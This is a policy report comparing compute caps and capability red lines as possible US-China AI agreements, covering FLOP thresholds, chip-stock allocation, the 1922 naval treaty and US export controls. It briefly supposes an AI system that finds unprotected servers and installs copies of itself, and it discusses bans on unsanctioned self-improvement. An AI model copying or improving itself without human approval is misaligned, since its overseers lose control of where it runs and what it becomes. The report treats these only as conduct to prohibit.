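# Compute caps and capability red lines: which could the United States and China agree on?

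## Two kinds of limit, and what it means for rivals to accept one

Scientists, campaigners and policy analysts have proposed two kinds of limit on advanced artificial intelligence for an agreement between the United States and China, the two countries that lead in developing it. A compute cap sets a numerical limit on the computing power used to train or run an AI model. A capability red line prohibits a particular AI ability or action, such as a system copying itself to other computers without human approval, regardless of the system's size. The common view is that the two governments could agree on a red line far more easily than on a cap.

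By December 2026 they had signed neither. In November their leaders did reach an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* no written statement from the talks contained it. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.)

### Compute, and limits set in numbers

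Developers make a modern AI model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months processing a vast body of text or other data and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the data. Compute is the computing power used for training and for running the finished model for users. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications. FLOP measures the total work in a training run, while FLOP per second measures the rate of work. Because chips differ, analysts convert a stock of them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same computing capacity. The H100 is a widely used AI processor from the American company Nvidia.

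An H100 chip working at half its peak speed in low-precision arithmetic performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Sixteen of them would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 of them would take under three hours to perform 10²⁴ FLOP and about four months to perform 10²⁷.

Proposed compute caps differ widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside a monitored facility.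 In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a much higher cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on all the computation behind a model's output, plus a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on the speed at which a model may run. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the figures Scher and colleagues use. A new run of that size would be illegal under the MIRI draft but would use less than a hundredth of Aguirre's allowance. How much a country gives up by accepting a compute cap therefore depends on where the cap is set.

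A compute threshold is measured in the same unit as a cap, but exceeding it triggers a duty, such as registration or testing, rather than a ban. Keep the Future Human includes a threshold alongside its cap, and would require developers to report the compute of every model above 10²⁵ FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement estimates that about 30 models had passed that level as of 2025, starting with GPT-4.

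Negotiators would also have to agree on what counts toward a model's total compute. The appendices to Keep the Future Human count fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) as well as the original training run. For a distilled model, which learns from the outputs of a larger one, they also count the larger model's training. They exclude trial models that developers discard on human judgement. Each of these rules affects which companies' products exceed the limit, so even a single-number limit leaves much to negotiate.

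### Limits on what a system does

The best-known red line on self-copying comes from the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Chinese and Western scientists adopted in Beijing at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The signatories wanted to rule out any AI that can make copies of itself or increase its own abilities "without explicit human approval and assistance". They applied the same rule to AI that builds new systems as capable as itself or more so. The prohibition covers two things that later arguments often treat separately: autonomous replication, in which a system spreads copies of itself, and self-improvement, in which it makes itself or a successor more capable. Copying or improvement that a human has explicitly approved and helps with does not cross the line.

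The scientists' Beijing wording restricts what AI systems are "able to" do. *AI red lines* (2025), from the World Economic Forum, has a narrower rule that AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves. A system that could copy itself but never has would break the Beijing rule but comply with the narrower one. To enforce a rule about ability, testers have to find out what a system could do before it does it, whereas a rule about conduct can be enforced with penalties afterwards, though these may come too late.

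The World Economic Forum piece, whose contributors include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, also separates red lines on how people use AI from red lines on how AI systems behave. Requiring human control of military decisions is a rule on use, since it binds commanders. A ban on self-copying is a rule on behaviour, and it binds the system's makers regardless of what anyone asked the system to do. According to the piece, a good red line is clear enough to measure, forbids something obviously unacceptable, and applies everywhere.

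Two hypothetical models show that compute caps and capability red lines can rule out different systems. The first is a small model trained with 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which monitoring would begin under the MIRI draft. It finds unprotected servers and installs working copies of itself on them, which is exactly what the Beijing red line forbids, yet it is far below every cap and threshold described above. The second model only predicts the weather, so it crosses no red line, but training it took 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twice what even Aguirre's ceiling allows.

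Proposals for caps make some allowance for this. The technical body that would run the MIRI agreement could authorise specialised training runs, for example for medical purposes, so a weather model might be allowed as an exception. And if the developer of the small model had distilled it from a giant one, the giant's compute would count towards the small model's total under Aguirre's rules. Aguirre concedes the general point, calling compute a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. The advantage of using compute is that a developer can work out the FLOP of a training run before it starts, but can find out what the model can do only by testing it during the run or afterwards.

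### Four questions about negotiability

A limit's negotiability is how likely both governments are to sign it, get it accepted at home and keep to it, and at what price. That comes down to four questions:

- Would both governments sign?
- What would each want in return?
- Could each get the limit accepted at home?
- Would each keep it once it hurt?

Diplomats call talks between governments Track I. Track II means talks between scientists, scholars or former officials who do not speak for their governments. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) classifies the International Dialogues as Track II. A joint Track II statement is evidence that informed people in both countries see the same danger, but it is weak evidence that either government would sign an agreement, because the signatories give up nothing on their country's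 behalf. Expectations for Track I are much lower. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against treating the official dialogue as an arms-control negotiation and considers even a joint definition of red lines too ambitious for the next phase.

What each side would want in return depends on who is ahead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a scenario in which an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips, and China threatens war unless development slows. The resulting deal would mostly involve China checking on the United States, and might also give China the previous generation of models or a share of the economic gains. In less extreme conditions, chips are the most likely thing to be offered in return, for reasons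 given under the fourth premise below.

Winning acceptance at home is an obstacle for both governments, though outsiders can see much less of it in Beijing. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), fear of falling behind China has become a powerful argument against AI regulation among both Republicans and Democrats. Any treaty limit would face that argument. Unclear responsibility within each government is another obstacle, because a government can hardly promise to enforce a limit before deciding which office would do so. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies with some part in governing advanced AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluations, release decisions or talks with China. China's ministries and agencies have a similar problem, though its structure is different.

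The last question is whether both countries would keep to a limit after signing it. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that parties abandon agreements in two ways: they leave openly and build what they like while their former partners remain bound, or they stay and cheat. Its example of open exit is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the tonnage of battleships. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) addresses cheating with a formal model of a pause in AI development by the two countries. For the pause to hold, each country has to gain at least as much from cooperating as it costs to watch the other closely enough to discourage cheating. Chips also keep accumulating while both sides comply, so the later a country cheats, the faster it could reach the frozen frontier. Both governments might therefore keep to a limit in its first year but not in its fifth.

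Whether governments would accept a limit is a separate question from whether it would make AI safe. Scher and colleagues believe their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if governments adopted it today, but they admit that the political will for it does not exist. Conversely, both governments could quickly sign a prohibition so loosely worded that no developer changes anything. Effectiveness still affects what governments will agree to, because a government will not give up much for a limit it thinks useless, though it may readily sign an ineffective one that requires no sacrifice.

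### The common view as five premises

The *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, which campaigners launched at the United Nations in 2025, describes red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree" and calls on governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. The reasoning behind this confidence in red lines, and the matching pessimism about caps, has five premises.

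1. Red lines forbid what neither side wants.
2. Red lines leave the balance of power between the two countries alone.
3. Compute caps cost money and military strength.
4. Compute caps are entangled with export controls.
5. Compute caps need intrusive inspection.

The case for premise 1 is that an AI system spreading beyond anyone's control would threaten both Beijing and Washington, and that rivals still share an interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders. Premise 2 is about relative gains, meaning what a state wins or loses compared with its rival. If both give up something neither could use, neither moves ahead. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar point about the November understanding on military decisions, saying it had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.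 He was talking about a rule on use, so his remark doesn't show that the same is true of a ban on self-improvement.

Evidence for premise 3 comes from people who favour a cap. Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their own draft that it gives up the American lead in AI and imposes costs on industry and financial markets. China would refuse for the opposite reason, that a cap would keep it from catching up. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, judges China extremely unlikely to accept real constraints on its ability to close the gap. Siddiqui and colleagues observe that both governments regard leadership in AI as critical to national security as well as to the economy.

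Export controls are national rules that forbid the sale of chips and chipmaking tools abroad or require a licence for it. The United States uses them to restrict China's supply of the chips that a cap would count. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, the US rule of November 2026 on rented computing power requires a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to the equivalent of more than roughly 760 H100s. A Chinese negotiator could therefore easily answer a proposal to limit compute by saying that the United States already limits it, but only China's. CFR lists loosening these controls as one of three ways to change Beijing's attitude to talks, and Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, treats a bargain with China over the controls as one of two directions American policy could take.

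Premise 5 depends on what verification would involve, that is, how each side would check on the other. In the pause that *Agreements Have a Clock* examines, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters. The MIRI draft goes further, placing American and Chinese inspectors on site and requiring both to approve any run above 10²² FLOP. Its drafters accept that this could leak sensitive information. Aguirre rejects the premise. He argues in *Keep the Future Human* that because so few companies make advanced chips, checking a cap would need the cooperation of only a handful of them, using readings from the hardware and no direct access to data or models.

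Even if all five premises are true, they do not quite show that red lines are easier to agree on than caps, because two describe red lines, three describe caps, and none compares them. If a ban on unsanctioned self-improvement kept a company from a profitable way of doing research, that red line would cost money too. And if inspectors had to enter the same data centres to check the ban, intrusive inspection would count against both kinds of limit.

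## What a compute cap would cost each country

Under a compute cap, a country's developers lose the models they would have built above the limit, and the country's position relative to its rival may weaken. Both losses would be far larger under the MIRI draft than under Aguirre's plan, whose ceiling is a thousand times higher.

### One cap above today's models and one far below

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre defines his ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP to cover preparing a model's data, training the model and running it. His speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second is roughly the speed of 100,000 H100 chips working together. He includes it because the most capable systems need a great deal of compute to run as well as to train. Both numbers are starting values that governments could adjust. When he proposed them in 2025, no developer was known to have used as much as 10²⁷ FLOP.

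The MIRI draft would monitor training runs above 10²² FLOP, ban those above 10²⁴, and limit post-training, which includes fine-tuning, to 10²³ FLOP. The post-training limit would leave developers little room to improve their existing large models. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities is about the size of the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory, according to MIRI.

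The largest training run listed by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models and chips, is xAI's Grok 4 from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is half of Aguirre's ceiling and 500 times MIRI's. Newer models may well be larger, but developers rarely publish their training compute. A commenter on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates about 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and for an OpenAI model code-named Spud. The commenter reasons that 300 megawatts of electricity would supply about 200,000 H100s, which could perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months at 40% of their peak speed. This is an outsider's guess, but if it is right, the most advanced American models are already at or slightly above Aguirre's ceiling.

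Chinese developers have more room under Aguirre's ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company ByteDance used 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Doubao-pro, which is 25 times MIRI's ceiling but only a fortieth of Aguirre's. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, developers starting from Grok 4's level would reach Aguirre's ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP in about five months, while those starting from Doubao-pro's would take about two years and three months. Doubao-pro may not be China's largest run, so the real delay could be shorter, but an identical rule would still restrain American companies first.

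MIRI's ceiling would stop frontier training in both countries at once. American developers would lose more. They could no longer use their larger supply of chips to train better models, but they would keep some of their gains, because the draft lets people keep using existing models.

### Dividing the chips between two countries

Both proposals limit individual training runs or systems, but neither limits how many chips a country may have. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that keeps its chips could break the agreement and quickly resume a forbidden project. Negotiators might therefore want to limit national chip stocks as well, and they would then have to decide each country's share.

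The newest estimate, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), is that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. At those shares, the United States has about 12.3 million, China 1.7 million and everyone else 3.1 million. The shares and the total come from separate counts, so the table below shows only rough magnitudes.

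| Rule | United States (H100-equivalents) | China (H100-equivalents) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement, today | 12.3 million | 1.7 million | 7.2 to 1 |
| Freeze at today's stocks | 12.3 million | 1.7 million | 7.2 to 1 |
| Both countries cut by half | 6.2 million | 0.9 million | 7.2 to 1 |
| Equal ceiling of 5 million | 5 million | up to 5 million | as low as 1 to 1 |
| Equal ceiling at China's present stock | 1.7 million | 1.7 million | 1 to 1 |
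| Equal ceiling per training run only | 12.3 million, free to grow | 1.7 million, free to grow | no limit |

Under a freeze, both countries could keep using the chips they have but would give up the ones they would have added. According to sales figures in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If national stocks grew at the same pace, in a one-year freeze the United States would give up about 18.5 million H100-equivalents and China about 2.6 million. The United States would give up seven times as much, but China would be agreeing not to reduce the United States' seven-to-one lead.

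An equal ceiling at China's present stock would require no cuts from China today. The United States would have to give up 10.6 million H100-equivalents, or 86% of its stock. That hardware would be worth about $330 billion at the 2025 price of about $31,000 per chip implied by MIRI's figure of $500,000 for sixteen chips. The actual value would be lower because newer chips deliver more compute per dollar, but no American president could easily defend giving it up. With a ceiling of 5 million H100-equivalents, the United States would still lose more than half its stock, while China could almost triple its own.

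Halving both countries' chip stocks looks fair. It would keep the ratio the same and shrink the gap from 10.6 million chips to 5.3 million. Whether this helps China depends on what the chips are for. About 58,000 H100s could repeat the Grok 4 training run in 100 days, so China's remaining 0.9 million would be plenty for one very large project. But China would be proportionally as far behind as before in how many experiments it could try and how many AI systems it could keep working at once.

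This is why the leader prefers a freeze, which takes the present distribution of compute as the natural starting point, while the follower prefers an equal ceiling, which ignores what each country has already built. Both rules sound neutral, but each side is more likely to propose the one that favours it.

China's interest is less clear if it expects to fall further behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could be around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Epoch AI projects that Chinese production will narrow the gap in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, to 11-fold by 2028, but that Nvidia will by then get nine times as much compute as Huawei from each gigabyte. Multiplied together, these produce a gap of about 100-fold in compute. China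 also obtains foreign chips, so its total supply is larger than Huawei's output. Still, if these forecasts are right, a freeze at today's ratio may be better for China than several more years of competition. Chinese leaders who expect to catch up would object that the freeze keeps them behind.

Before bargaining over shares, the two governments would have to agree on what each country has now. In May 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters and China had 15%. The newer estimate uses customs and production data instead of a count of clusters, so the difference doesn't prove that China's share fell. But five percentage points of the world stock is about 850,000 H100-equivalents, and a Chinese negotiator would prefer the older figure. Smuggled chips add to the problem. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had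 brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Beijing would have to declare these chips to count them in its baseline, and leaving them out would give it a hidden reserve.

Five American companies hold about 71% of the world's AI compute, some of it in data centres outside the United States. If a cap covered only chips inside the United States, these companies could avoid it by moving chips abroad. The cap could instead cover all the chips they own, but Washington would then have to enforce it at data centres in other countries.

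### The battleship ratio of 1922

The United States, Britain and Japan faced a similar choice in 1921, when they were competing to build battleships. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that all three stop building and scrap many of the ships they had. Each fleet's existing strength would determine its future share. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set the ratio at 5:5:3, allowing the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000.

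Japanese naval planners had wanted 70% of the American tonnage, which they thought was enough to defeat a fleet that had crossed the Pacific, but they got 60%. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew that the Japanese government would accept the lower figure if it had to. The two countries also disagreed about the baseline. Hughes had listed the battleship *Mutsu* for scrapping as unfinished, but the Japanese delegates insisted that it was complete and kept it.

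Japan had reasons to accept a smaller share. Its navy took up nearly a third of the national budget, and the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the United States could build far more ships in an unlimited race. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made a smaller Japanese fleet more useful in its own waters.

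The arrangement ended because opinion in Tokyo changed. Many Japanese naval officers regarded the ratio, which was close to a freeze, as a humiliation, and a 1930 treaty that gave Japan a larger share in some classes of smaller ships did not satisfy them. In 1934 Japan, the follower, demanded a "common upper limit", the same maximum for all three navies. The United States and Britain refused, Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and the limits expired at the end of 1936.

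A compute treaty based on existing stocks would give China about 14% as much compute as the United States, far less than the 60% that Japan came to reject in the naval treaty. The two countries could still agree if Chinese leaders believed, as Katō did, that unlimited competition would leave their country worse off, and if the United States offered something comparable to the promise about the islands. The naval treaty lasted fourteen years, which suggests that a government may accept an inferior share for a time but its successors may not. Navies also responded to the limits on battleships by building powerful cruisers, whose number the treaty did not limit. Developers under a compute cap could similarly turn to better algorithms.

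### Money and military strength

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and most AI compute is outside the companies that build the leading models. Much of that compute would still have lawful uses under a cap on training, so the cap would not waste all of the money. But companies and their investors are also spending because they expect models to keep improving. A low cap would end that expectation and reduce the value of the companies, chip orders and power plants that depend on it.

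A high cap could save money. The cost of training frontier models has been rising about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the successor to a $100 million run today would cost about $1.2 billion two years later. If each company spends that much mainly because its rivals do, a common limit would let them all spend less without falling behind. The naval powers made the same calculation when they limited their fleets in 1922. The cap would bring this benefit only if both countries complied, and most of the savings would go to the companies that were spending the most.

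China currently has less AI revenue to lose. Epoch AI estimates that its six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But the Chinese government treats compute as public infrastructure. Its "East Data, West Compute" programme, which directs computing work from the crowded eastern cities to the west, had a 2025 target of 300 exaFLOP per second (3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second) of national capacity (Hanso 2025, *More than Meets the AI*). The data centre described in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, in Inner Mongolia, contains Huawei chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. It has cost an estimated $6.4 billion so far, and Epoch AI expects the total to reach $13.3 billion by early 2028.

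At its raw speed, the Horinger site could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in a little under five months. China could therefore build a good deal more before a cap at that level constrained it, although chips may lose much of their raw speed when they exchange data during a large training run. Under the MIRI draft, a site like Horinger could run existing models under supervision but could not train a new one to compete with the best, even though China would have spent billions to reach that level.

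The military loss is harder to calculate because the same general model can write software, look for security flaws and sort through intelligence reports. The MIRI draft binds the signatory states as well as their companies, so either country would break it if its armed forces secretly trained a larger model. The cap would mostly affect general-purpose systems for cyber operations, planning and analysis, and would affect narrow systems much less. Aguirre points out that AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4. A model that recognises vehicles in satellite pictures can also be small.

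Governments would also weigh the capabilities they might have developed without a cap. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across almost all cognitive work. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. If officials believe that the first country to build AGI will gain a lasting military advantage, they may see giving up the chance of that advantage as a very large sacrifice, even if today's models would add little to their forces.

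### Why the number would have to keep falling

A fixed cap in FLOP does not hold models to a fixed level of ability, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally able models with less compute, through better algorithms and data selection. Stanford HAI's report gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer weights than Grok 4 but achieves comparable results on several benchmarks.

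Scher and colleagues use a rate of threefold a year for these gains. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates close to it: a halving of the required compute every eight months, a gain of about threefold a year, and a guess of about fourfold from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. At threefold a year, after *n* years a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what takes 3ⁿ × 10²⁴ FLOP today. The 500-fold gap between MIRI's ceiling and Grok 4 closes when 3ⁿ = 500:

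*n* = log 500 / log 3 ≈ 5.7 years

With a fourfold annual gain, the gap closes in about four and a half years. Aguirre cites a slower rate of 2.5-fold, from research on image recognition, which would close it in almost seven. The title of a forum post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, suggests a much faster rate for matching what other developers have already achieved. At that rate, the gap would close in about eighteen months. All these estimates come from years in which developers had more and more chips for their experiments, and progress might be slower under a cap. But even the lower rates would make a fixed ceiling obsolete within a decade.

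The two governments would have to divide the ceiling by three every year to keep the same level of ability out of reach. After a little more than four years, the ban would start at 10²² FLOP, the level at which only monitoring begins under the current MIRI draft. The threshold for monitored clusters would also fall, from 16 H100-equivalents to fewer than six after one year and to a single chip after two and a half. Eventually it would cover even ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

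Each reduction would need the consent of both countries. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body could update the thresholds, and its director-general could change the key ones for up to thirty days in an emergency, but either the United States or China could veto the changes. A government whose developers had become especially good at training small models would have a reason to veto a lower threshold. The two countries would thus have to renegotiate the number every year or two, each time to lower it.

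MIRI's answer is to restrict research as well as training. Its draft would prohibit or require review of work on methods that greatly reduce the compute needed for general-purpose AI, on more efficient AI chips, and on training spread across many separate locations. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted work, which makes enforcement more feasible than it sounds. They also argue for acting before a breakthrough arrives, because it might come with little warning. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone brought a 7.2-fold efficiency gain, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

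MIRI's research restrictions would make the cap more durable, but they would require both countries to give up more and would change who benefits. Under an equal ceiling alone, Chinese engineers could make up for scarce chips by finding more efficient methods, which MIRI's rules would prevent. A ban on designing better AI chips would also keep Huawei behind Nvidia, which already has better designs. The training ceiling treats the two countries equally, but the research rules act more like a freeze, which the leader has more reason to like. American companies would still lose a lot, because they too would have to stop the research their next products depend on.

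### Would the cost prevent an agreement?

Supporters of a high cap can fairly reply that the third premise is too broad. A ceiling well above every existing model would constrain almost nobody when governments sign it, but that period would be short. As recently as September 2025, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked forecasters whether anyone would use 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. The unofficial estimates suggest that American companies have now done so, and another forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, projects 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a model in 2028. If compute grows fivefold a year, raising the ceiling from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP would delay the constraint by only about seventeen months. A high cap can still be useful because it lets governments agree before anyone has to cancel a project, but it postpones the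 argument over what each country would give up until the cap starts to constrain them.

An equal ceiling would favour China in the size of training runs, because American developers would reach the limit sooner and Chinese developers could then draw level. But the United States would still have about seven times as many chips. It could try more experiments below the ceiling, serve more users and run more AI systems at once, each within Aguirre's speed limit. It could also restart large-scale training faster if the agreement collapsed. An American negotiator might therefore accept an equal ceiling on each run but refuse equal national stocks of chips, and a Chinese negotiator might worry about the chips the United States kept. According to the second premise, red lines have the advantage of leaving the balance of power alone. Some caps would nearly do that too, but which ones depends on whether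 the balance is measured in models or in chips.

A more fundamental reply is that both countries gain if the danger is real. Aguirre argues that no country would control a superintelligence, so the winner of a race would win nothing. Scher and colleagues believe that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to make governments stop. A simple calculation shows what that argument requires. Suppose a government values its country's present position at 100. It believes that an unlimited race ends in catastrophe, worth 0, with probability *d*, and otherwise leaves the country at 100 + *g*. A cap that preserves the present position is better on average if

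(1 − *d*)(100 + *g*) < 100, or *g* < 100*d* / (1 − *d*).

With *d* at 10%, the limit on *g* is about 11, so a government would still choose the race if it expected success to make its country more than 11% better off, unless it gave extra weight to avoiding ruin, as most people would with extinction. With *d* at 1%, an expected gain of just over 1% would be enough. If a government expects to lose the race and end up worse off than now, *g* is negative and the cap is better at any level of danger. The leader therefore needs a firmer belief in the danger to prefer the cap than a follower that accepts it is losing.

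Even if both governments feared superintelligence, they could fail to agree on a cap. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, another country would reach the frontier in perhaps a couple of years, so both would want other countries to join. They would still have to choose between a freeze and an equal ceiling, and each would be better off under a different one. In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan all wanted to save money on battleships, but they spent weeks arguing over whether Japan should have 60% or 70% of the American tonnage.

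## How chip export controls affect talks about a cap

China has about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States, partly because American companies have needed a licence since 2022 to sell their best chips to China. China would therefore enter talks about a cap with its compute already limited by controls that the United States imposed unilaterally. According to the fourth premise, these controls make a cap harder to agree on.

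### Chip controls from 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the first broad rules on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them, and chipmaking, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). BIS has described the aim as restricting China's ability to buy advanced chips or to make chips "critical for military advantage".

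Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) quotes the historian Chris Miller, who gives a more specific reason. Officials at the National Security Council had concluded that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. Many experts believed at the time that better models came mainly from more data, more weights and more computing time. A compute cap rests on the same idea, that limiting chips limits models.

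In October 2023 BIS extended the controls to less capable chips and required licences for more countries, to stop buyers from rerouting shipments. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that Washington had "constantly overstretched the concept of national security" and should remove the controls without delay, according to ECNS's *MOC slams new chip restrictions by U.S* (2023).

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion framework, which would have sorted the world's countries into three groups. A US-led group could have bought chips almost freely, while China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes could have bought none. Dozens of countries in between, including India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, would each have had a national quota. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed compared the framework to the Allied rationing system of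 the First World War in *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025).

BIS set the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. In effect, the United States alone set a compute quota for each country through the framework, and it set China's at zero.

One reason for worldwide export rules was that Chinese companies could rent chips abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. The Trump administration decided in May 2025 not to enforce those rules. At the same time, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American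 export rules. SHINE's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'* reported that China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls "to restrain and suppress China".

### The H20, the H200 and Beijing's own restrictions

Nvidia made a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the American limits. Washington banned its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July. According to a Tom's Hardware article reposted on SoylentNews, Beijing then stopped its largest technology companies from buying certain Nvidia products made for China, claiming that domestic chips were now as capable. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market, once 95%, had fallen to almost nothing by the end of the year.

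President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200, with 25% going to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the conditions in January. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test samples before export, and buyers had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely. The government would collect its 25% as a duty when the chips, which are made in Taiwan, entered the United States on their way to China.

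By May 2026 the Commerce Department had reportedly approved about ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 H200 chips each, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak speed, so 750,000 of them would have added about 44% to China's estimated stock of 1.7 million H100-equivalents. But in July a US commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

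The Chinese government was turning away Nvidia H200 chips that its own companies had wanted. Alibaba and ByteDance had reportedly been ready to order more than 200,000 each. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which carries a Reuters report, says about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Those chips represent roughly a third as much compute as China is estimated to have. Chinese companies' interest in the chips was therefore greater than Treasury Secretary Bessent's November remark about "a paucity of orders from the Chinese", reported by Reuters and carried by AsiaOne, might suggest.

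On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, but did not explain why. Its licensed sales there had reached $2.4 billion in the previous quarter, about 2% of its revenue, based on figures in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

### The rule of 16 November 2026

BIS had released a new rule the day before Nvidia's announcement. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, whether in a single data centre or several linked ones. Companies from other arms-embargoed countries face the same limit.

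The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. A data centre that was serving Chinese companies above the limit has 90 days to obtain a licence, and one that starts doing so later must apply for one first. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient is American and the exporter files monthly reports. The rule formally abolished the Diffusion framework as well.

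At the working speed assumed earlier, 760 H100s would take about 15 days to reach the MIRI ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP and about 42 years to reach Aguirre's ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP. A Chinese company can still rent, without a licence, enough compute to train a modest model, but it cannot train one close to the frontier in a single overseas data centre.

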